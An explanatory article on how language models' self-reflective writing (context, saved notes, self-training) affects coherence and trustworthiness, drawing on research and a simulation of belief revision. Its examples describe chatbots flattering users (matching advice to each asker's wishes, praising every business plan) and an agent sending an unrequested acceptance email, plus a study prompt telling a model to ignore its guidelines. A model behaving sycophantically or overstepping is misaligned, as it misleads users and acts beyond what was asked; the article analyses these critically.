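# Self-reflective writing by language models and its effect on their coherence and trustworthiness

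## What it means for a language model to reflect in writing

Self-reflective writing by a language model is text in which the model describes or assesses its own answers, beliefs, values or conduct, and that can affect its later behaviour. A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with other software around it. If a chatbot writes a paragraph about a mistake in its last answer, that paragraph can affect its next answer. The paragraph can also be saved in notes that the model reads weeks later, or engineers can use it to train the model further. Researchers have tried all three, sometimes just to get better answers and sometimes in the hope of making the model more coherent and trustworthy.

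### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds.

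A model's context is the text it can read while it produces its next words. In a chat, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written. The probabilities of possible next words also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its training examples. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so only the context changes during a conversation.

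Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input and affects which words are likely to come next. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. If the model begins with "Yes", the most likely continuations are those that usually follow a yes, such as reasons why 91 is prime. If it first writes that 7 times 13 is 91, "no" becomes a far more likely answer than "yes". Developers use this effect when they train models to write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before a final answer.

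A choice that the model has not written down does not constrain what it writes later in this way. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one.

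In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a model had settled on a number, its shares of "yes" answers across the ten questions would add up to one. Seven of the models answered "no" every time, so their sum was zero. One version of GPT-4o came close to one, at 1.085, but this was probably luck, because the same version reached 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

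Larger models also have this problem, and Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove why in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. If two secret words both fit the conversation so far, some guess will require one reply for the first word and a different reply for the second. A model that reads only the conversation has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. They documented the failure in the chat products built on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which discard the model's hidden reasoning between turns. A private written memory, which the software puts back into the context at each turn, restored consistency.

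A language model can still plan more than one word ahead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that researchers at Anthropic saw the company's model Claude prepare the rhyme word "rabbit" before it wrote the line. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the model can recompute such a plan at every step from its weights and the text so far. It cannot recover an arbitrary choice this way, because nothing in the text indicates which number or object it chose.

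### Three routes from writing to behaviour

Suppose Ana and Ben own a café and disagree about whether to sign a five-year lease. Ana, who wants to sign, describes the lease to a chatbot, and it recommends signing. Ben, who does not want to sign, gives it the same figures in a separate conversation, and it recommends against signing. The figures are enough to decide the question, because at that rent the café would lose money every month.

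When a model gives conflicting advice in two conversations, neither conversation contains the conflict, because the model processes each one independently. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that a model which gave harmful advice in one session has no memory of it in the next and no commitment to correct it. Users often assume otherwise. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who asked a model to retrieve instructions or code from earlier conversations that it could not see. A model can write about its conflicting advice only after a person or a piece of software puts both answers into one context.

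Ana pastes Ben's conversation into hers. The model writes that it gave opposite recommendations on the same figures, that each matched what the person asking wanted, and that the café cannot afford the rent. It then revises its answer and advises against signing. The review influences the new answer because it is in the current context, and methods in which a model drafts, criticises and revises an answer rely on this. The effect ends when the text leaves the context. If a third partner opens a new conversation the next morning, the model starts from the same weights as before, with no trace of the review.

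By default, everything a model writes stays in its context. *PENCIL* (2025) observes that this includes reasoning steps that are no longer relevant, and proposes letting models erase reasoning they have finished. The surrounding software can also remove text, as chat products do when they drop hidden reasoning, and a user can edit a message or start again.

Text in the context is available to later steps but may not help them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists the ways written reasoning can go wrong: its content may be incorrect, it may misrepresent the computation that produced the answer, and later steps may ignore it. *StateWise* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 240 conversations where users set rules and later changed them. The model followed 79% of the rules in force. When instructed to write out the current rules before each answer, it did worse on every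 measure, and its lists matched the true rules 0.3% of the time. A larger model might keep a better list, but the result shows that keeping a false record can do more harm than keeping none.

Notes for later sessions extend the reach of a text beyond one conversation. Suppose the chatbot can save a file, and writes in it: "On leases, compare the rent with the takings before considering what the user wants." A month later a florist asks about a lease, the software finds the note, and the note enters the new context. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop, with two equations that look like this in simplified form:

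action = π(input, R(M, input))

new M = U(M, input, action, outcome)

M is the stored memory, R the procedure that reads from it, π the model that acts on what it reads, and U the procedure that writes, merges and deletes entries. The model's actions determine what goes into memory, and the memory shapes later actions, so Du warns that one bad entry can mislead the system for many steps. If the chatbot had instead noted that café leases are usually affordable, the error would have carried over to the florist's case.

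A note lasts until it is deleted or overwritten, but it has an effect only when the reading procedure brings it into the context. Du distinguishes three ways to decide what to keep. Programmers can set rules, such as having records expire after a fixed number of days. They can give the model commands for saving and searching, and leave their use to the model. Or they can train the model to manage its memory by rewarding success at the task.

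Models also differ in how they use a record. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when testers supplied an earlier state, some models treated it as settled, while others took it as new information and decided again, often with a different result. Six of the paper's twelve main newer models never changed the decision, while all nineteen older ones changed it at least once. A chatbot that decides again may contradict the advice it gave last week, even when it has a note of that advice.

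Training changes a model's weights. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. For each token in an example, the training software adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the examples. If the model wrote the examples, it becomes more likely to write similar text again.

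In the café case, engineers might collect a thousand pairs of conflicting recommendations, have the model write a review and a revised recommendation for each pair, discard the poor ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. The florist would then not need a note, because the changed weights affect every conversation. What the model learns depends on the examples. Training on the figures and the revised recommendations makes it more likely to give such recommendations. Training on reviews, or on diary entries and letters about the model's character, makes it more likely to produce that kind of writing, and only an experiment can show whether its advice also improves.

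The effect lasts until further training changes the weights again. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats the loss of earlier skills during new training as a central difficulty, and describes mixing old examples in with the new as one remedy. Deleting a note is easier than undoing a training run, which requires developers to restore an earlier copy of the weights or train again.

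People mostly decide what goes into training. Tao and colleagues found that in most projects where a model supplies text for its own training, people set the goal and design every stage of the process. Some projects keep only examples whose answers pass a check for correctness. Others keep the answer on which several samples from the model agree, so if most samples wrongly recommend signing a lease, that advice goes into training. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, regard a system that improves itself without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm.

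### Coherence and trustworthiness

Coherence can mean that all of a model's statements could be true together. Huang and colleagues tested this with a longer guessing game, in which a model might agree that its secret object is heavier than an elephant and, many questions later, that it is lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games of up to 250 questions, and GPT-4o in 173. When the context named the secret object at every step and included the correct rankings of weight, size and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 games.

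Coherence can also mean giving the same answer to the same question, regardless of the wording, the day or the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems still produce inconsistent outputs from identical or similar inputs. Another sense is consistency between what a model says and what it does. A chatbot that claims to put the figures before the user's wishes but then recommends whatever the user wants is incoherent in this sense, even if it makes the same claim every time.

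Trustworthiness is the degree to which others can rightly rely on a model. Its three parts are accurate answers, true self-reports, and safe and predictable conduct. A self-report is a statement by a model about its own states, reasons, values or past actions. The self-report "I followed Ana's wish" could be just a plausible guess based on how chatbots generally behave, even if the model's advice about the lease is correct. Accurate answers and true self-reports do not guarantee safe conduct either. A model with access to Ana's email might give sound advice and describe its reasons truthfully, but still send the landlord an acceptance that nobody had asked for.

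A model that contradicts itself has made an error. If it tells Ana that the café can afford the rent and tells Ben that it cannot, one of those answers is false. Coherence is much weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy, because false statements can also agree with one another.

Consider a chatbot that reviews business plans for strangers. At first its verdicts are erratic, and it praises one weak plan but criticises another just like it. It then writes a reflection on this unevenness, resolves to encourage everybody, and starts praising every plan. The chatbot is now more coherent in all three senses. Its verdicts don't contradict one another, since they concern different plans, they no longer vary with the wording or the day, and they match its declared policy of encouragement. But the people with bad plans, some of whom used to get a warning, now get none, and nobody can learn from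 the praise whether their plan is good. This fault is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth. It led to a contradiction in the case of Ana and Ben only because they were asking about the same lease.

### Four questions to put to a study

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides correction into three roles: producing an answer, criticizing it, and revising it. A single model can fill all three, or a stronger model can supply the criticism. When a stronger model does this, an improvement may show only that the weaker model benefits from good criticism.

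Revisions differ in the signal that guides them. When the model has only its own judgement to go on, researchers call the revision intrinsic self-correction. In other cases, the model may have a test result, a search engine or a reference answer. The difference is easy to miss. In a method that Tao and colleagues describe, the model writes an explanation for each of its answers, but where an answer was wrong, it first receives the right one and explains that instead, so the correction comes from outside even though the model writes the explanation.

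A revised answer may be better than the first draft because of the extra computation or a second chance at the question. *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes a stricter test that compares a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning, slightly corrupted reasoning, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps as much as the model's own reasoning, the content of the reflection did not cause the gain. For training, the equivalent comparison is with a model trained on the same amount of other text.

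Researchers should name the sense of coherence or the part of trustworthiness they measured. Counting how often Ana and Ben get the same recommendation measures stability. To learn anything about accuracy, the researchers would have to check the recommendation against the café's accounts.

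## Arguments about whether writing can be self-reflection

The café chatbot read its two conflicting recommendations, wrote that each had matched the wishes of the person asking, and changed its advice. Anyone who wants to call this self-reflection has to defend four claims:

1. The text is about the model's own output or commitments.
2. The assessment depends on what it assesses, so a different output would have led to a different assessment.
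3. The assessment changes what the model does later.
4. The change is an improvement by a standard that the model can apply.

A horoscope may be about its reader and may change what she does, but it isn't an assessment of her conduct, because it would have read the same whatever she had done. None of the four claims is about consciousness, so a model could satisfy them all without having any experiences.

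### Who the diary is about

A diary entry written by a chatbot may not describe the chatbot. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small open model 25 times to write a diary entry as itself. The model was a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights. In 24 of the entries, the writer described a human day, with events such as waking to birdsong or jogging through a park. This is probably because the model learned what diaries look like from people's diaries. If so, the "I" in the entries refers to the kind of person who usually writes diaries, not to the model.

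Šekrst argues that anyone who explains the diary this way must explain the model's more sober statements the same way. The model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 runs, using phrases such as "As an AI language model". That phrase occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a text collection that approximates OLMo 2's initial training data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues its developers then used for fine-tuning. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 runs. An actor in *Hamlet* will claim to be Danish on stage and deny it in the dressing room, and everybody knows to believe the denial. Šekrst argues that we can't single out one of a language model's answers in this way, because the same process produces them all.

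This model was tiny by current standards, and Šekrst leaves open how a large chatbot with far more training in a particular character would write its diary. The argument is also weaker against a review than against a diary. When the café chatbot writes "I told Ben not to sign", Ana can scroll up and check, because Ben's conversation is in the context. She has no such transcript for checking sentences about the model's character or feelings.

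People also learn to write diaries by reading them, so a text with a borrowed form can still be self-reflection. Šekrst accepts that human talk about feelings is entirely learned. That talk is still evidence of feelings because there are independent reasons to think it depends on them. For a model, then, the question is whether its text would have changed if what it describes had been different but the request had been the same.

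That gives researchers a way to tell imitation from reflection. They could edit the café conversations so that the chatbot gave Ana and Ben the same advice, then ask for a review in the same words as before. A model that reflects will report that the two answers agree, while one that only imitates self-critical reviews will still confess to an inconsistency, because such reviews usually contain a confession.

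To test whether a diary about character depends on that character, the researchers would have to change the character. They could train one of two copies of a model to side with landlords, without describing this tendency in words, and ask both copies to write a diary. If only the altered copy mentions favoring landlords, its diary depends on the tendency. To test whether this is introspection, they could ask a different model to write the altered copy's diary after reading its past conversations. If that diary is equally accurate, the altered copy may be inferring its character from evidence available to anyone rather than introspecting.

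### Detecting a state and making up one's mind

Philosophers disagree about what self-knowledge is, and a model would have to do different things to satisfy each account. On one account, a person detects her own states, much as a thermometer registers temperature. The state exists first and causes the report. Gareth Evans described another possibility in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about the world rather than searching her mind for a belief, and her answer about the war also answers the question about her belief. Richard Moran built on this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), arguing that a person who answers in this way makes up her mind and so commits herself to her conclusion.

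A model can detect one of its own states only if that state exists before the model writes about it and affects what the model writes. The chatbot that plays 20 questions without settling on an object has no choice of object to detect. A tendency to please users would be present in the weights before anyone asks about it, but it might shape the model's advice without affecting how the model describes itself.

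Making up one's mind requires less at the moment of writing. The chatbot only has to compare the rent with the takings and conclude that the café cannot afford the lease. It can then add "I believe that the café cannot afford the lease" without any inner inspection. But afterwards the commitment has to govern what the model does, and it should give way to good reasons but not to mere insistence. A decision that a person makes in the evening normally lasts until morning, whereas a chatbot's conclusion lasts only as long as the context, note or training that carries it.

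Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely decided to stop and is now near the gaming table. The gambler can treat his decision as a fact about his psychology and conclude from his record that he probably won't keep it, or he can go back to his reasons for stopping and decide again. A model that reads its old note "On leases, I put the figures first" is in a similar position. It can use the note to predict what it will probably do, but the note would be a commitment only if the model looked at the reasons for the rule and followed it.

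Making up one's mind cannot explain past conduct. The chatbot cannot learn why it advised Ben against signing by thinking about the rent, because the cause lies in how it processed Ben's message. Its review contained both a conclusion from the figures, "The café cannot afford the rent," and a causal claim, "I followed Ana's wish." The transcript shows that the advice matched the wish, but not that the wish produced the advice.

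### Telling what one knows and transforming it

Research on human writing also bears on whether writing a text changes the writer. In *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished knowledge telling from knowledge transforming. In knowledge telling, a writer takes a cue from the topic and the genre, recalls something that fits, writes it down, and uses it as the cue for the next item. She stops when nothing more comes to mind, and her beliefs are unchanged.

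A writer who transforms her knowledge works out both what to believe and how to explain it to a reader, and trouble with one creates work on the other. Suppose Ana writes to her bank to explain how the café will pay the new rent. When she reaches the sentence that should give the monthly surplus, she finds that she cannot write it honestly, and this changes her mind about the lease.

Language models seem built to write whatever usually comes next, since they generate each new token from the text so far. A reflection written this way might include an admission and a resolution only because reflections usually do, and it might leave the model's advice unchanged. But the same process can also produce a calculation that overturns the model's initial view. For example, a model inclined to call 91 prime can correct itself by writing out 7 × 13 = 91.

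Researchers can test whether the end of the text depends on the middle by changing the middle. For example, they could raise the café's takings halfway through the review to a level at which the lease is affordable. If the chatbot still advises against signing in the same words, its comparison of rent and takings had no effect on the advice. A change in the advice would show that the comparison did affect it, at least within that conversation.

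### Why a model might improve without new information

Suppose a review really does depend on the earlier answers and really does change the next one. It is still not obvious why the change should be for the better. The model has consulted nobody and looked nothing up. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this worry with a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world, W everything the model has to go on (its weights and the context), and T the text it writes. T can depend on X only through W, so

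I(X; T) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reflects, its text cannot reveal more about the world than its weights and context already did.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, yet few people can name them at a glance. The café's figures were enough to decide the lease question from the start, so a review could improve the advice without adding anything to them. A review would not have helped if the decision had depended on whether the landlord was secretly planning to sell the building.

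Writing gives a model more steps for such work. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A transformer that answers immediately therefore has a fixed number of steps in which one result can build on another, however long the question is. Each token it writes before answering allows another pass through the layers, which can build on the results of earlier passes.

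*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes for an input of n tokens. With no written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. This class probably excludes tracking a pea under five cups through a list of swaps of any length. A number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can track the pea and imitate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to the overview *On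 the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These results concern what is possible in principle. "Probably" means that a claim depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs that written steps are enough also assume a slightly modified network and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

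The pattern appears in practice. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared short direct answers with written reasoning in three models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge. The models already did well on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some had been in their training data, so they had less room to improve, but the contrast is still large.

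This counters the claim that a model cannot gain anything from its own text. It doesn't show that the gain comes from self-reflection, because a model that works through a sum is writing about numbers, not about itself. Writing is also not the only way to get extra steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares it with designs in which a model runs further rounds of internal computation without producing words.

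### When judging is easier than producing

A better argument for self-critique is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. If a model is better at checking answers than at finding them, it can produce several and keep the ones it judges good.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let u(x, y) be the true quality of that answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the average quality of the model's answers. A judge g, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score û(x, y), and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. The filtered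 model gives answers in proportion to

f(y | x) · w(û(x, y))

and the generation-verification gap is the average quality after filtering minus the average quality before:

gap(f, g) = J(filtered f) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then judges its own answers and keeps 40 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. 80% of the kept answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A judge that gives every answer the same score has a gap of zero, and one that scores wrong answers higher than right ones has a negative gap.

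Song and colleagues measured the gap in models of the time, using 128 sampled answers per question. On school mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasons before scoring, but the smallest models had almost none. On trivia, the gap stayed below one point at every size of Qwen-2 tested, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be far easier than solving, only the largest models gained anything. Filtering raised the accuracy of the biggest Qwen-2 model from about 9% to about 26%, but didn't help the version with 7 billion weights. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training, but little checked Sudoku. So a given model may be unable to check a problem even if checking it is easy in theory.

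The result on trivia may depend on how well a model has learned the facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All eight learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, though this gap usually closed with more training. In these tests, however, the researchers supplied the wrong answers. A model that checks its own work has to reject answers it has just found plausible, which is probably harder.

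Comparing a model's raw accuracy at writing and judging can also make it look like a better judge than it is. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, had models write sentences containing certain words and then judge whether the sentences met the requirement. A model with 780 million weights got 27% of the sentences and 42% of the judgements right. Pang and colleagues conclude that judging is easier, but a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. Only the largest of their three models, with 11 billion weights, judged more accurately than it would have by always giving the same answer. Training on self-judgements did raise accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31% to 37%, which suggests that the judgements were useful there.

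Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which means shifting a model towards the answers that it scores most highly itself. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives the whole answer y to question x, and let r(y | x) be the model's own score for that answer. A sharpened model answers x with a y whose score is the highest or close to it. Their theorems use the simplest score, r(y | x) = log π(y | x), so the best answer, y\*(x), is the whole answer that the original model is most likely to give. Huang and colleagues call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) with a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the questions.

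A model may not give its most probable answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose the café chatbot starts its advice with "Sign" 60% of the time and then divides evenly among six justifications, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time it starts with "Don't", and nine times out of ten it continues with the same sentence about the rent, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the chatbot always picks the most likely next word, it starts with "Sign", even though its most likely complete answer starts with "Don't". Sampling many answers and comparing their probabilities would find the more likely answer. Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 samples per question on seven models and six tasks, and it often improved accuracy.

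The method works only if the model already gives the best answer sometimes. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, finding it takes about a thousand samples on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with the average of 1/p across prompts, where p is the probability that the model gives the best answer to a prompt.

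The more serious limit is that sharpening is defined without reference to truth. It helps when better answers are more probable, as correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to be for one small model. When a misconception is the most probable answer, sharpening makes the model repeat it more often. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved. Within two or three rounds, the gap shrank almost to zero. Single answers improved, but a large batch of answers became less likely to contain a correct one. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

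### Why coherent beliefs can be false

A sharpened model with a small δ gives nearly the same answer every time, so it is coherent in the sense of being stable. Logical compatibility is no more reliable than stability as a guide to truth. For example, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions without contradiction if the answers don't constrain one another, and only one of them gets every answer right.

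A contradiction also doesn't show which statement to give up. The café chatbot could have removed its contradiction just as thoroughly by telling both Ana and Ben to sign. The same problem arises when a model adjusts its judgements and principles to one another until they fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Agreement is good evidence when it comes from independent sources. Suppose two witnesses independently answer yes-or-no questions, each correctly 70% of the time. Both will be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If the second witness merely repeats the first, that figure is only 70%. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. A model's answers vary more than copies of a newspaper do, but they come from the same weights and are likely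 to share mistakes.

A model also cannot be relied on to notice every contradiction. Davidson and colleagues taught their models an invented fact, then trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models switched to the new answer, but when asked about each answer separately, they often accepted both as correct. Such a model looks coherent to anyone who only asks it the question, but it might approve a draft containing the outdated answer when reviewing its own writing.

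A model can also apply the wrong standard. If the chatbot that resolved to encourage everybody softened a harsh verdict on a business plan, the new verdict would be better by the chatbot's standard, whether or not the plan could work.

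## A simulation of belief revision through self-written text

A language model can contradict itself even if every text it learned from was consistent. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, built artificial societies in which they could observe such contradictions arise. They then tried to remove the contradictions by training the models on their own writing. This early study used toy models whose vocabulary consisted only of 200 names and two words for comparing them. This simplicity let Betz and Richardson control all the training text, which nobody could do with the vast training text of a commercial chatbot.

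### How consistent authors produce an inconsistent model

Suppose three authors write about the heights of three tennis players, Kim, Lee and Mo. From tallest to shortest, the first author's ranking is Kim, Lee, Mo. The second author's is Lee, Mo, Kim, and the third author's is Mo, Kim, Lee.

| | Kim is taller than Lee | Lee is taller than Mo | Mo is taller than Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | no |
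| Second author | no | yes | yes |
| Third author | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

No author contradicts herself, but the three majority views cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) describes it as a more general form of the doctrinal paradox. In that older paradox, a majority accepts each condition for a conclusion, but most members of the group reject the conclusion because no majority accepts all the conditions.

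The dilemma needs at least three sentences. Any two majorities share at least one member. That member is consistent and accepts both sentences, so the two sentences must be compatible. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the three sentences they accept can be inconsistent.

A language model can inherit the conflict because training makes it match how often claims appear in its texts. If the three authors write equally often about every pair, Kim is taller in two-thirds of the sentences comparing Kim with Lee, so the model learns to give that claim a probability of about two-thirds. It learns the same probability for the other two majority views, so its most likely answers to separate questions about the three pairs contradict one another. Betz and Richardson found a similar cycle in XLM-RoBERTa, a real model from 2019, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris,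 and Paris north of Warsaw.

To test this explanation, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 objects and wrote short texts containing only sentences she believed. Some texts included arguments, which gave two comparisons and then a third that followed from them. In half of the societies, authors compared only objects that were fairly close together in their rankings and left readers to infer the rest. For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a new model on 100,000 of its texts.

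The researchers measured a model's beliefs by hiding the comparing word in a sentence and taking the probability the model gave to "taller" as its degree of belief. They compared this with the authors' vote ratio, in which an author counts as 1 if she can express the belief, 0 if she can express the opposite, and 0.5 otherwise. When more than two-thirds of the authors could express a view, the models' beliefs typically differed from the vote ratio by 10 to 16 percentage points. When no author could express a view on a pair, the vote ratio was 0.5 by definition, but the models still held firm beliefs, typically 34 to 44 points away from it.

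Some models contradicted themselves in one out of five tests, and models tended to do so more often when their society's vote ratios were also contradictory (correlation 0.54). Lacking another explanation, Betz and Richardson conclude that voting causes the contradictions. But this correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained, and the firm opinions about pairs nobody had compared may be a second source of contradictions.

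### Reflective equilibrium as a training loop

The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed reflective equilibrium as a method for justifying and revising beliefs about what is right. Suppose a woman believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that she was right to miss a lunch she had promised to attend when her neighbour needed a lift to hospital. She can weaken the principle or decide that she was wrong to miss the lunch. Either change may conflict with something else she believes, so she keeps revising her beliefs, possibly without learning any new facts, until they fit together.

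Betz and Richardson used a simplified version of Rawls's method. A model examines a few of its beliefs at a time and makes them fit together better, in the hope that its beliefs as a whole become more coherent and eventually stop changing. Every sentence in their artificial language compares two objects, so the language cannot express principles. Rawls's method allows principles to be revised, but here the model cannot revise the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C.

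Each model went through 600 rounds of the following loop:

1. The software finds sentences that the model strongly believes and makes 200 prompts from them.
2. The model continues each prompt in five ways, which tends to produce consequences of the sentences in it.
3. The software discards malformed sentences and texts with fewer than six good ones, and keeps only texts whose probability, by the model's own reckoning, is in the top 15%.
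4. The software hides the comparing word in each remaining sentence and trains the model to restore it.

No step in the loop checks for contradictions or rewards consistency. Betz and Richardson describe the texts as simple "self-reflections", although they never mention the model. The loop is closer to Evans's example of a person who answers a question about her beliefs by thinking about the world.

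### Measuring the contradictions

To measure contradictions, Betz and Richardson took sets of three sentences that cannot all be true, such as the majority views about Kim, Lee and Mo. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the model's beliefs in them, from weakest to strongest. The second and third sentences together imply that the first is false. In fuzzy logic, the belief in "second and third" equals the weaker of the two beliefs, x₂, and the belief that the first is false equals 1 − x₁. A conclusion should be at least as credible as the premises that imply it, so x₂ should be no greater than 1 − x₁. In other words,

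x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

If the left side is positive, it is the size of the violation. Beliefs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 violate the rule by 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2. Beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 do not violate it. Complete certainty about all three sentences gives the largest possible violation, 1.

This measure can count reasonable uncertainty as a fault. Suppose someone thinks that exactly one of the three sentences is false, with a 50% chance that it is the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. She should then give the sentences a 50%, 70% and 80% chance of being true, which breaks no rule of probability. A model that has learned the three authors' vote ratios is in a similar position. It contradicts itself only when it turns its probabilities into definite answers, as chatbots usually do.

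The loop substantially reduced the violations. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed widely and compared only nearby objects, the share of sets with a violation fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%, as did the average size of the violations. Betz and Richardson then ran the same loop with texts from the original corpus instead of the model's own and saw no comparable gain. Extra training therefore doesn't explain the result, and neither does practice with arguments, because the corpus was full of them.

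A model could also avoid every violation by having no opinions, since beliefs of 0.5 never break the rule. Betz and Richardson checked for this by averaging (1 − 2x)² over the model's beliefs x, which gives 0 if every belief is 0.5 and 1 if the model is certain about everything. Most models started out more confident than the vote ratios warranted. Self-training sharply reduced their confidence and then raised it again, in some cases above the level of the vote ratios. The loss of confidence may explain part of the early improvement, but the models still had opinions at the end. Their beliefs also changed less and less from round to round.

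### Writing down what one does not yet believe

Betz and Richardson think the loop works because a model writes down inferences whose conclusions it does not yet believe. Suppose it believes to degree 0.8 that Kim is taller than Lee, to degree 0.7 that Lee is taller than Mo, and to degree 0.5 that Mo is taller than Kim. When a prompt contains the first two sentences, the model writes that Kim is taller than Mo, because it was trained on thousands of texts in which two such comparisons lead to a third. It believes this conclusion only to degree 0.5. If training on the sentence raises that belief to 0.7, the belief that Mo is taller than Kim falls to 0.3. The violation disappears, because 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.

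The models' texts fit this account. Most sentences had no logical connection with earlier ones, but those that did were far more likely to follow from them than to contradict them. The models also sometimes wrote sentences that they rated as improbable when tested separately. Such sentences have the largest effect in training because training lowers −log p, which is about 2.3 for a word with a probability of 0.1 but only about 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9.

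The account also explains why disagreement among the authors did not prevent the improvement. The authors held different beliefs but argued in the same way, so a model could learn valid inference from all of them. In societies of 25 authors, models that learned from authors who strongly disagreed even ended up with fewer violations than models whose authors mostly agreed. Human authors are less helpful for learning valid inference because they also make invalid arguments.

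This evidence for the mechanism is indirect. A stronger test would remove the inferred sentences from the models' texts and train on what remained. The loop also starts from the model's strongest beliefs and keeps its most probable texts, so some of the gain may come from reinforcing what the model already favoured.

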